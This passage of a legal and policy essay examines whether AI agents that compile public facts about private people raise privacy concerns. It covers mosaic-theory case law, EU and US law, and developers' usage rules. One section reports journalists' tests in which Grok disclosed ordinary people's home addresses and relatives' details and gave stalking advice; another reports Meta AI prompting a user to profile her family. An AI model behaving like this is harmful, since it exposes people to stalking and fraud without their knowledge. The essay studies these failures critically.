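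The ruling applied only to what federal agencies must release, because the Court was interpreting a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The FBI could withhold its compilation, but a journalist with enough time could still visit the courthouses and compile the same list.

### Twenty-eight days of driving

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need a warrant for a search, so it matters which of their acts count as searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), an act has counted as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

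In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), the law professor Orin Kerr explains that courts traditionally asked whether each step of an investigation, taken separately, was a search. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court considers the two acts separately. When no single step is a search, the investigation as a whole isn't one either, however long it lasts. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court held that police could use a radio beeper to follow a car, because anyone on the road could have seen where it went.

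*United States v. Maynard* (2010) broke with this approach. Police suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, D.C., of dealing cocaine and attached a GPS device to the Jeep he drove. They had a warrant, but they installed the device a day late and outside the area the warrant covered. For 28 days, the device recorded the car's position every seven seconds while the car was moving, producing more than 2,000 pages of data.

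Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for a federal appeals court, held that the month of tracking was a search even though each trip took place in public. He argued that Jones had never exposed the whole month of trips to the public, because a passer-by might see any one of them but the chance that a stranger would see them all was practically nil. He also argued that the trips revealed more together than separately. An observer learns little about a woman from a visit to a gynaecologist, but a good deal more if she also goes to a baby shop a few weeks later. Ginsburg compared his reasoning to the government's own argument in the secrecy cases, and Kerr named the new approach in a blog post the same day.

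Taken alone, the argument about probability is too broad, because it would make any long enough series of public acts private, including 100 identical drives to the same office. If a stranger has an independent 90% chance of seeing each trip, the chance of seeing all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The argument about inference is more selective and fits Dana's case better. Her finishing time links a forum account to her name, and a post on that account reveals her date of birth. Those two facts are enough, and a stranger could easily come across both.

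### Jones and Carpenter

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court reviewed the *Maynard* ruling on the tracking of Jones, Lawrence Maynard's co-defendant. All nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search, but the majority relied on the police's trespass on the car to attach the device. Five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that went further.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, accepted short-term tracking on public streets. He thought long-term tracking went beyond what society expects of the police in most investigations, and that four weeks was surely too long, though he didn't set an exact limit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to be able to learn their politics, religion and sexual habits "more or less at will".

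Alito's reasoning depended partly on cost. Before computers, he wrote, following someone for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Similar difficulty and expense kept strangers from compiling a file on Dana.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of the Court applied this reasoning to mobile phones. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to, which contained 12,898 location points over 127 days. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be. It stressed that police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements cheaply, without choosing a suspect in advance.

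The phone companies already had these records, and under the third-party doctrine, people lose their Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The Court refused to apply the doctrine to these records because a phone creates them automatically and is close to a necessity.

### Three tests for a mosaic

Kerr finds three different tests in *Maynard* and the separate opinions in *Jones*, and he considers all of them unclear.

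| Judge | Test | Kerr's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ginsburg | How likely was a stranger to observe the whole? | It could mean one stranger or all strangers together |
| Alito | Would the surveillance surprise society? | Most people know little about how police investigate |
| Sotomayor | How much power does the surveillance give the government? | Phrases such as "more or less at will" do not set a legal standard |

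Ginsburg's and Alito's tests would both protect Dana less if cheaper technology led many people to use AI agents to look each other up. Ginsburg's test would weaken because a stranger would be quite likely to see all of Dana's public facts together. Alito's would weaken because people who know that an agent can compile a dossier in minutes will be less surprised to find that someone has one.

Sotomayor's test works in the opposite direction, because a tool that makes it easier to learn about people gives its user more power over them. The test is vague, but this makes it the most useful of the three for thinking about AI agents. She was concerned with what a government could do to its citizens, so the test would need adapting to cover a stranger who can't arrest Dana but may be able to use a file on her to empty her bank account.

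### Kerr's four problems

The first of the four problems Kerr raises, which he calls the standard question, includes choosing a test. A court also has to decide which stage of surveillance creates the mosaic. Police might collect many records without combining them, or combine them in a database that nobody analyses. For an AI agent working with public facts, the outcome could depend on this choice, because the facts are already available and the agent mainly finds and combines them.

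The second problem is grouping, or deciding which separate acts of surveillance to count together. Kerr imagines a GPS device that switches on for one hour a day over 28 days, and asks whether that is 28 days of monitoring or 28 hours. Courts would also have to decide whether to add camera footage to phone records, whether to combine the work of different officers or investigations, and how soon old surveillance stops counting.

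Even after a court finds that a mosaic of observations counts as a search, it must judge whether that search was reasonable. Courts have established rules for searching a house, a car or a suspect's pockets, but each mosaic may combine a different set of surveillance methods. A warrant must also describe a particular place and the evidence police expect to find there, which is hard to do for a month of assorted observations.

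The last problem is the remedy. If tracking became a search only on the tenth day, a judge would have to decide whether to exclude all the evidence or just what police gathered from that day on. It would also be unclear who could challenge the search, and what should happen if police would have found some of the evidence anyway.

Kerr accepts that new technology can give police too much power and that courts may need to restore the balance, but he thinks they should reject the mosaic theory. He argues that courts would need years to work out how to apply it, and by then the technology would be obsolete. He adds that judges are poorly placed to estimate what people expect of the police, and that their rulings might discourage legislatures from passing clearer privacy laws. Detectives have also always combined innocent-looking facts to build enough suspicion to justify a search. Kerr would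 instead have courts rule that certain steps are always searches, as the Supreme Court did in *Katz* when police recorded calls from a phone booth.

The decisions after *Carpenter* partly support him. A student note in the *Texas Law Review*, *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* (2021), describes one court that held that obtaining two days of cell-tower records was not a search, and another that held that obtaining three days was. The second court reasoned that three days hardly differed from the seven in *Carpenter*, but by the same logic, two days hardly differ from three. The note also points out that an officer can't tell in advance whether the next query will require a warrant.

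### Counting hours or regulating the tool

Christopher Slobogin (2012), in *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, replied to Kerr by drafting a statute. He relies on the principle of proportionality, under which police need a stronger justification for a more intrusive search. When police watch a particular person or small area in public, he measures intrusiveness by how long they watch in total.

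| Total time | Justification police need | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | A good-faith belief that it can serve a legitimate law enforcement purpose | None |
| More than 20 minutes, up to 48 hours | Reasonable suspicion: the search will more likely than not lead to evidence of wrongdoing | Court order, except in an emergency |
| More than 48 hours | Probable cause: the search will more likely than not produce significant evidence of wrongdoing | Warrant, except in an emergency |

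Kerr's puzzle about the GPS device has an answer under the statute. Slobogin adds up the time, so one hour a day for 28 days counts as 28 hours, and police would need reasonable suspicion and a court order. The order lasts only 48 hours, after which they would have to justify the surveillance again.

Slobogin took his thresholds from rules about detaining people. Police can stop someone on the street for at most 20 minutes, and they can hold someone they have arrested for up to 48 hours before consulting a judge. Police and judges know these rules, which makes the statute easier to apply. But the rules don't measure how much surveillance reveals, since watching a woman for 20 minutes outside an abortion clinic may reveal more about her than watching her for two days outside her office.

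Time would be an even worse measure of what an AI agent does. Chen and colleagues' agent could compile a profile within 10 minutes, half of Slobogin's lowest threshold. Slobogin applies his thresholds only to watching people and places, and he puts searches of records in a separate category. But his statute shows that any numerical limit needs a unit that tracks the harm, and hours, pages and facts can all fail to do so.

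According to the *Texas Law Review* note, David Gray and Danielle Citron argue that courts should look at how police gather information rather than how much they gather in a particular case. A court would ask whether a technology could support broad and indiscriminate surveillance if the government were free to use it, considering what it can do, how widely it can operate and how much it costs to use. If so, every use of it would be a search, even for a minute.

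This removes most of the grouping problem, because there is nothing to add up. But it also treats the mildest use of a technology like the worst. An AI agent with web search might well meet Gray and Citron's test, because it could profile every teacher in Dana's city. A rule based only on the tool would then apply equally when the same agent checks a builder's references.

Kerr later made a similar proposal himself, but based it on the type of record. Under his "Source Rule", learning any fact from a protected record would be a search. A record would be protected if nobody could have collected it before the digital age, the person had no meaningful choice about creating it, and records of that type tend to give an intimate picture of someone's life. Dana's staff page would fail at least the first condition, since schools printed staff lists long before the web.

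### Two hours in Chatrie

In *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they take any amount of phone location data.

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Video showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data about the phones in a certain area at a certain time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of these users, including movements outside the 150-metre radius. Finally it named three of the nine, including Okello Chatrie.

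The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. At that rate, two hours produce about 60 readings per person. The records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 readings a day, so seven days would contain about 700. Google's readings were far more precise, but police obtained many fewer, covering a much shorter period.

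The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much about a person's life. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, replied that even a single visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private. She also rejected the idea that Fourth Amendment protection begins only when an intrusion goes too far. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, police had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation.

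In footnote 9, Kagan listed the questions that a time limit would raise. She asked whether a search would begin at two hours, six hours, one day or six days. She asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could take the data from 6 a.m. to noon, wait half an hour and then take another six hours. She also asked whether state and federal police investigating the same crime would each get their own allowance.

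These are close to the questions Kerr had asked about grouping, but the Supreme Court drew the opposite practical lesson from them. Kerr had argued against treating a series of innocent steps as a search, while Kagan argued against giving police a period before protection begins. Both arguments favour a rule that doesn't depend on quantity, and the Court's holding has the form Kerr recommended in 2012, in which one kind of step is always a search.

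A search can still be legal, so the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. Even if it wasn't, Chatrie may lose, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that Carpenter lost on that ground after winning in the Supreme Court. The ruling also has little immediate effect on Google, which moved Location History to users' own devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

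### Is the mosaic theory finished?

The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may be the "practical end" of the mosaic theory. If two hours of location data are enough for a search, courts no longer need to ask when small pieces of data add up to one. Kagan's opinion never uses the word "mosaic", and her remark about intrusions that go too far is hard to reconcile with any test under which surveillance becomes a search only as it accumulates. In 2012 she had joined Alito's opinion in *Jones*, which distinguished short-term from long-term tracking. Her opinion in *Chatrie* abandoned that distinction for phone location data, and Alito defended it in dissent.

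On another reading, aggregation still matters, but it now explains why the law protects a whole type of data. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* had found this reasoning in *Carpenter* five years earlier. According to the note, the Court first asked whether cell-tower records could reveal the private details of a life when combined, and then whether police had taken enough of them in that case. On this reading, *Chatrie* keeps only the first step.

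Kagan's opinion is good evidence for this reading. She wrote that a time limit does little to protect people when officials can choose their two hours from an "all-encompassing database". In her view, the danger is that access to records of everyone's movements gives the government a "virtual panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where guards could watch every inmate. Police who know when a crime took place can pick the most useful two hours afterwards, so taking only a small sample doesn't make the database less powerful.

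This reasoning also helps to answer an objection by Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed that there had been a search but would have treated the data as Chatrie's property. Gorsuch asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade someone's privacy when an officer could follow him for two hours without carrying out a search. The two methods might reveal the same trips. But an officer has to choose whom to follow in advance, and can follow only one or two people. With the database, police could look back at everyone who had been near the credit union. It is hard to explain why two hours of data deserve more protection than the officer's notes without considering the collection as a whole.

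Aggregation can't be the whole explanation, though. Alito pointed out that bank records can also show whom people donate to and which doctors they see, yet the Court left in place its 1976 decision denying them protection. If revealing so much about a person's life were enough, the Court should have protected bank records too. Alito also asked what would happen to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments.

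Kagan gave other reasons that have little to do with joining facts. A phone goes with its owner into private homes, where even tracking a beeper can be a search. Users consult Location History as a kind of diary and reasonably think of it as their own. They also don't share the data with Google in the ordinary sense of wanting someone else to see it. Solove, commenting in the week of the decision, finds three limits on the third-party doctrine in the opinion. The first, and the only one that concerns aggregation, is that the doctrine may not apply to an "exhaustive chronicle" of someone's life. It also may not apply to data that people create by doing things they can hardly avoid, or to data they regard as their own.

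The second reading is therefore better, though aggregation is one reason among several. The first reading is right on the narrower point that police can no longer argue that they took too little phone location data to count as a search. The Court didn't decide whether the amount of data still matters for other methods, such as networks of cameras that read number plates. A judge who wanted to say that a month of plate readings is a search but an hour isn't would have to explain away Kagan's remark about going too far.

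### What carries over to a private compiler

*Chatrie* gives less support to protecting public facts than its language about panopticons might suggest. Google kept Chatrie's movements in a database that strangers couldn't open, whereas Dana's school, her local newspaper and the race organisers published most of what a stranger can find about her. *Reporters Committee* and *Maynard* are closer to her situation, because the convictions and the car journeys were already public before anyone compiled them. But the Supreme Court decided *Reporters Committee* under a statute about government records and upheld *Maynard* on the separate ground of trespass. The Court's firmest constitutional ruling on location data concerns records that were never public.

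More basically, the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and people acting on its behalf. Kerr explains that a private person's surveillance on his own account can't be a Fourth Amendment search. The mosaic theory therefore gives private developers of AI agents an analogy but imposes no duty on them, though other laws may.

The analogy is weakest where the cases depend on government powers. Police can compel a company to hand over its records and can arrest people based on them, while a stranger who asks an AI agent about Dana gets only what the agent can find. Dana may also never learn that anyone compiled a file on her, whereas a defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence.

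Government and private surveillance can be hard to separate. Kerr asks what should happen if a company gathers the data and the government only analyses it, or the other way round. According to Just Security, *Chatrie* didn't settle whether police may buy from data brokers what they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. A detective who asked an AI agent to compile Dana's public pages would raise a similar open question. The Fourth Amendment would not apply if her former partner made the same request, even though the agent could produce the same file.

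## What do the law and developers' own rules already forbid?

The Fourth Amendment does not stop Dana's former partner from compiling a file on her, but other laws might, depending on where the two of them live. European Union law still protects a fact about Dana after someone publishes it, whereas American privacy statutes mostly do not. Other American laws apply only to certain uses, people or kinds of fact. AI agent developers' own rules mostly forbid revealing private facts or compiling facts for a harmful purpose.

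### Public facts in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, even if it is public. Anyone who collects it needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent. A stranger compiling a file on Dana wouldn't have her consent, so they would probably have to claim a "legitimate interest", which is valid only if her rights don't outweigh it. They would normally also have to tell her about the file within a month.

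The rules are stricter for facts about health, religion, politics and sex life, with an exception for facts that a person has clearly made public herself. It is hard to say whether this exception covers Dana's forum posts about her injured knee, because she described the injury without saying who she was.

The EU's highest court has treated gathering facts about a person as an intrusion separate from publishing them. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man complained that a search for his name brought up two newspaper notices from 1998 about the sale of his property to pay debts. The court held that Google might have to remove the links even if the newspaper could lawfully keep the notices online. It reasoned that searching for a name produces a profile of the person from facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect.

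The European Court of Human Rights, which isn't an EU court, took a similar view in 2017. Tax records are public in Finland, and two companies had published the incomes of 1.2 million people and offered them by text message. The Finnish authorities ordered the companies to stop publishing on that scale. The court held that the order did not violate their freedom of expression, because a country can let people look up records without letting anyone distribute them in bulk.

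Regulators have applied the GDPR most forcefully to Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from public websites and sold a face-search service to police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU law doesn't apply to it. The decisions suggest that the GDPR forbids this kind of collection, but the Dutch regulator complained that earlier fines hadn't changed the company's behaviour. The EU's AI Act now bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, but the ban doesn't cover biographies or writing.

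The GDPR may not apply to Dana's former partner at all, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier law with the same exemption, a Swedish parish volunteer had made a web page about her colleagues, which mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. The court held that the exemption did not cover a page anyone on the internet could read. A man who keeps a file about his former partner on his laptop has a better claim to the exemption than Lindqvist did, although he may be far more dangerous. An impostor working for profit would find it harder to argue that the activity was personal.

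### Public facts in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. About 20 states have passed their own, and these laws generally exempt publicly available information. California's exemption covers government records and anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. That probably includes all six items in Dana's table.

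The law may treat facts inferred from those items differently. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see the inferences a business draws about them to build profiles, even if the underlying facts were public. On that view, a company might not have to show Dana her marathon results but would have to show her the date of birth it had worked out from her posts. The opinion doesn't bind courts, and the statute applies only to fairly large businesses and those that trade heavily in data.

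The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports made from public facts. A company that assembles information about people and sells it for decisions about jobs, credit, insurance or housing must limit who can buy it, let people dispute errors and take reasonable steps to make it accurate. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the Act. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which makes recruitment software, arguing that the Act covers its assessments of candidates.

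Whether the Act covers a report depends on the report's intended use. The Act could help Dana if a background-check company confused her with another Dana Reyes and she lost a job. It wouldn't apply to an impostor who compiled the same file to use when calling her bank, and it mostly wouldn't apply to an employer who looked her up without buying a report.

California's Delete Act covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a state platform called DROP to send one deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers had to start processing the requests in August 2026 and must check for new ones every 45 days. However, they can keep publicly available information, such as many public records. A deletion request also works only if a company has stored the information, and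 an AI agent can gather it afresh whenever somebody asks.

Other laws protect the home addresses of people in dangerous jobs. In July 2020 a lawyer with a grudge, who had compiled a dossier on the federal judge Esther Salas and her family, went to her New Jersey home and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that November. Judges, prosecutors, police officers and some others, but not deputy head teachers, can now tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. A company that doesn't comply within ten business days may owe $1,000 per violation.

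### Free speech

An American law against compiling public facts would face a challenge under the First Amendment. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned a judgment against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. The Court held that a state can rarely punish someone for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down Vermont's limits on selling records of which drugs doctors prescribed and using them for marketing, and observed that creating and sharing information is speech.

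A later case concerned the compiling of public information. A blogger writing as "Publius" searched public sources for the home addresses and phone numbers of 40 California legislators who had voted for gun control, and published them as a list. The state had the list taken down under an address-protection law. In 2017 a federal judge blocked the state from applying the law to the blogger, partly because the information was already public and the list was a form of political protest.

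Courts have upheld narrower laws, at least for now. In 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss a case against Clearview under the state's biometric privacy law, although the photographs came from public websites. In 2024 a federal judge upheld Daniel's Law against a challenge by data brokers, who appealed. Each law covers one kind of fact and addresses a clear danger. A general ban on compiling public facts would also apply to biographers and reporters, so it would be much harder to defend.

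### When the file is for fraud

Compiling an impersonation kit can be a crime before anyone uses it. US federal law prohibits possessing another person's "means of identification" with the intent to commit a federal crime or a state felony. The definition includes any name or number that can identify someone, alone or with other information. In Britain, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess any article for use in fraud, including electronic data. Supplying an article is also a crime if the supplier knows it was made for fraud or intends someone to use it that way.

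These laws fit an impersonation kit better than any privacy statute does, but they depend on the intent of the person compiling it, which the file itself may not show. A page with Dana's birth date, former address and sister's name could belong to a fraudster or to a friend planning a surprise party, and the developer whose agent produced it may have no way to tell which.

### Laws on imitating people

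An FTC rule in force since April 2024 bans posing as a business, a government body or anyone who works for one. It would apply to recent scams that used fake executives and officials. It may also cover an impostor who writes to a school's payroll office as the school's deputy head, but not one who calls Dana's bank as Dana, a customer, though that call would still be fraud. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of any individual. An early version of the proposal also covered companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, impostors will use.

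American laws on likeness grew out of disputes about advertising, and many apply only to commercial uses. Tennessee went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. The NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a national right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

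In 2025 the Danish government proposed using copyright law to give everyone a similar right, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. The proposal covers realistic imitations that someone shares with the public without consent, and exempts parody and satire. It would help the victim of a fake video on social media, but it might not cover a cloned voice on a private call to Dana's sister, because a call that only she hears might not count as shared with the public.

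The Tennessee law and the two proposals concern voices and appearances, so they would not apply to a clone that only writes like Dana unless it used her name or picture in a way they forbid.

### Where a developer could be liable

Most of these laws apply first to the person who compiles or uses the facts. That person may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, so victims and regulators have good reason to look at the developer.

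The closest American precedent is *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). In 1999, Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an internet information service, to find Amy Boyer's Social Security number and workplace. He then went to her workplace and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a company selling personal information must take reasonable care not to endanger the person it concerns, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable. The court found that obtaining a work address does not invade someone's privacy, since anyone can see a person going to work, but that a seller could still be careless in giving the address to a stranger.

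This reasoning applies well to an agent that compiles a file on Dana, but the precedent binds only New Hampshire's courts, and the facts were different. Docusearch sold information about a named person to a client, and one of its contractors had tricked Boyer into revealing where she worked. A developer that sells general access to an agent would argue that it knew nothing about the user's request.

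It might also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. That defence is stronger if the agent only links to Dana's staff page than if it writes a new profile, because the law doesn't protect a company that helped to create the content. Courts haven't yet settled whether the law covers an agent's summary.

Liability for imitation can depend on a tool's main purpose. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to imitate a particular person without authorisation, so it would apply more easily to a "Dana voice generator" than to a general agent. Companies that sell clones can be liable more directly. In 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed two voice actors to proceed with state-law claims against Lovo, which they accuse of selling clones of their voices.

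European law restricts developers more. The GDPR's household exemption covers the individual user, but according to its preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for personal processing. In *Google Spain*, the court held a search engine responsible for the profile that its results create, even though a user had typed the name. A consumer agent that searches, selects and summarises facts about Dana does more than a search engine, so its developer would struggle to argue that it has less responsibility. If a recruitment firm builds a service on the agent, the firm would normally have the main duties and the developer would act on its instructions.

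The EU's highest court extended this approach in *Russmedia* (December 2025). A user of a Romanian website had posted a false advertisement offering sexual services in a woman's name, with her photographs and phone number. The court held that the website's operator shared responsibility for the data. It also held that operators must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser is the person described.

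### What developers' own rules cover

Developers publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do, and the developer can suspend those who break it. A behavioural specification describes how the model should respond.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* deals with aggregation most directly. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *anthropic api usage policy*, which tracks changes to it. One clause forbids combining personal data "from multiple sources" to build profiles for sale or disclosure to third parties without the subjects' awareness and agreement. But the clause applies only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy", so it adds little to the other prohibitions except that Anthropic can act earlier, while someone is still compiling the data.

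Another clause, closer to Dana's case, forbids users to unmask people behind pseudonyms, compile dossiers or aggregate personal information "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". This clearly covers a kit meant for impersonating her, but not a neighbour who compiles the same file out of curiosity, unless that amounts to surveillance.

The policy forbids tracking someone without consent, even without a harmful purpose, by monitoring their location, online activities or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". Reading eight years of Dana's forum posts to work out her movements might break this rule, but copying the name of her old school from a newspaper wouldn't. The surveillance section as a whole allows for journalism and authorised security research. A separate rule bans impersonating real people to mislead an audience.

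Anthropic has also published examples specifically for agents. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, in a version from before the November revision, forbids creating profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". The rule mentions no harmful purpose, and "personal circumstances" could mean almost anything about Dana's family. Taken literally, it is the broadest rule on profiling that any of the five companies has published, and it could stop a user from using an agent to prepare for a school reunion.

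OpenAI has paid more attention to what kind of fact is requested. The *Model Spec* (2025) required models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information "even if the information is available somewhere online". A model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. OpenAI's *privacy designed with intelligence* also describes training models to decline some requests for public data about individuals.

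In one example in the 2025 Spec, a user asks for a list of everyone who works at a company, with their email addresses, home addresses and financial details. The model should refuse to provide the home addresses, phone numbers and financial details, but still help the user approach the company. The example gives little guidance on a request for 20 harmless facts about one employee.

In the same document, OpenAI told models to help users summarise, classify or reformat restricted material they had supplied. It reasoned that a new version adds little danger when the user already has the content. That is reasonable for translating a document but less convincing for an impersonation kit, where most of the danger can come from arranging facts the user already has. The exception also barred models from inferring missing parts of disallowed content, which might have stopped one from working out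 Dana's date of birth.

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026, reorganising the guidance around five values, including minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He reports that the section on the highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing models from "exposing private personal information". A new note says that a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the task, which matters when one agent can hand parts of a search to others. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

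OpenAI's separate usage policies, as of October 2025, mentioned aggregating and profiling, but only for people's private or sensitive information. Google, Meta and xAI have published less about combining facts. The table gives the date of each text because companies often revise these rules.

| Developer | Private facts | Joining public facts | Tracking and impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bans collecting non-public contact details, health data and the like without permission | Covered when the purpose is harmful or otherwise prohibited | Bans tracking without consent and misleading impersonation |
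| OpenAI, October 2025 | Models should refuse, even if the facts are online | Covered only for private or sensitive information | Bans unauthorised monitoring, and likenesses that could confuse people |
| Google, December 2024 | Bans using personal data without legally required consent | Not mentioned | Bans tracking without consent and deceptive impersonation |
| Meta (Llama models), April 2025 | Bans collecting private or sensitive facts without a legal right | Covered only when it means inferring private or sensitive facts | Bans impersonation without consent or a legal right |
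| xAI, December 2025 | Bans "violating a person's privacy" | Not mentioned | General ban on illegal, harmful or abusive use |

Under Google's and Meta's rules on personal data, the law determines what needs permission. For an American user, the exemption for public information therefore applies again. The same request about Dana could break Google's rules in Dublin but not in Dallas.

### What chatbots did when people asked

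In December 2025, journalists at the technology site Futurism tested whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, would reveal where people live. They typed in the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, usually with little more than the word "address" (Dupré, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*).

Grok gave a correct current home address for ten of the people the journalists asked about, an out-of-date home address for seven and a correct work address for four. In about a dozen cases it returned details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names, and it refused outright only once. These categories may overlap slightly. Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names and addresses, although the journalists had asked for only one fact and had not requested a profile.

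Nothing suggests that the 33 names were a random sample of private Americans, and people with rare names or long records with data brokers are easier to find. If the sample were random, the true rate of correct current addresses would probably lie between 17% and 47%. The test does show that xAI's ban on violating privacy did little to restrain Grok. Dupré notes that Grok's model card, which describes its safeguards, mentioned filters for harmful requests but didn't list requests for personal information among them. In a follow-up, Dupré found that Grok would also give advice on stalking.

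The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies the disclosures as an incident in which harm had already occurred. It relies on press coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation of the numbers.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests from the Futurism journalists, who didn't report how many requests they made. Sherman (2026) followed up in January, asking Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address". All four refused, according to his *Dear Chatbots*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

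Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find one. Both described public records and commercial people-search services. Gemini named several of those services straight away, and ChatGPT named ten when he asked for a list. He accepts that an ordinary search engine would return the same services, but argues that clear instructions make it easier to find someone.

His test was even smaller than Futurism's, with one conversation per chatbot and no named person. A chatbot that refuses to give "someone's" address might still look up Dana's, and one that explains how property records work might refuse to search them for hers. Neither test included a request for the kind of file an impostor would want, such as Dana's date of birth together with her old schools and sister's name, and a refusal to give an address is little evidence of how a chatbot would handle that request.

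Larger studies of agents have mostly measured whether they can find people, rather than how often they refuse to. The best set-ups in Wen and Li's test named almost half of their targets, so they can't have refused much more than half the time. But researchers designed those set-ups for the task, and an ordinary product might respond differently to a similar request from a member of the public.

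## Should AI agents refuse or slow down requests to compile facts about a person?

Developers' current rules depend mostly on the user's purpose, which a request for public facts about Dana often doesn't reveal. A developer could go further and have its agent refuse to compile facts about private people, or throttle such requests by slowing them, capping them or attaching conditions. Refusing all such requests would probably do more harm than good, because most people who look someone up are unlikely to be impostors or stalkers. The case for throttling is stronger, but it depends on how easily a malicious user can get the facts elsewhere.

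### Why restrict compilation at all

Compiling facts about a person used to take enough effort to protect most people. AI agents have removed much of that effort, but a developer could put some of it back. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2015) argued that solutions to government surveillance should centre on "introducing friction and inefficiency". They had warrants and encryption in mind, but a daily cap on how many people an agent will profile would work in a similar way.

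The person at risk also has no part in the conversation. When a user asks about Dana, the user benefits but she bears the risk. She doesn't know that anyone asked, so she can't object or correct mistakes. The developer will hear from users whose requests its agent refuses, but rarely from people in Dana's position, so its commercial incentives favour answering.

A finished profile is also more the developer's own product than a list of links is, because the agent decides which Dana Reyes the user means, drops what looks irrelevant and infers new facts about her. OpenAI tries to keep sites that mainly aggregate personal information out of its training data, but an agent that writes a profile of Dana produces much the same material as those sites.

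Sometimes the product itself suggests looking into a person. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that after Kalie Robins shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, Meta AI began prompting her to look into her own family. A developer can hardly blame the user for a compilation that its own product suggested.

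### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity partly because older theories of privacy dealt poorly with surveillance in public. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that every setting has norms about which information people may gather there and where it may go next. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a physician who may share a patient's symptoms or family history with another doctor to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

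The theory describes any flow of information using five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. When Dana mentioned her fortieth birthday on the forum, she was the sender, other runners were the recipients, and the terms were those of casual talk about a hobby. If an agent puts the birthday in a file for a stranger, the person concerned and the type of information stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms change.

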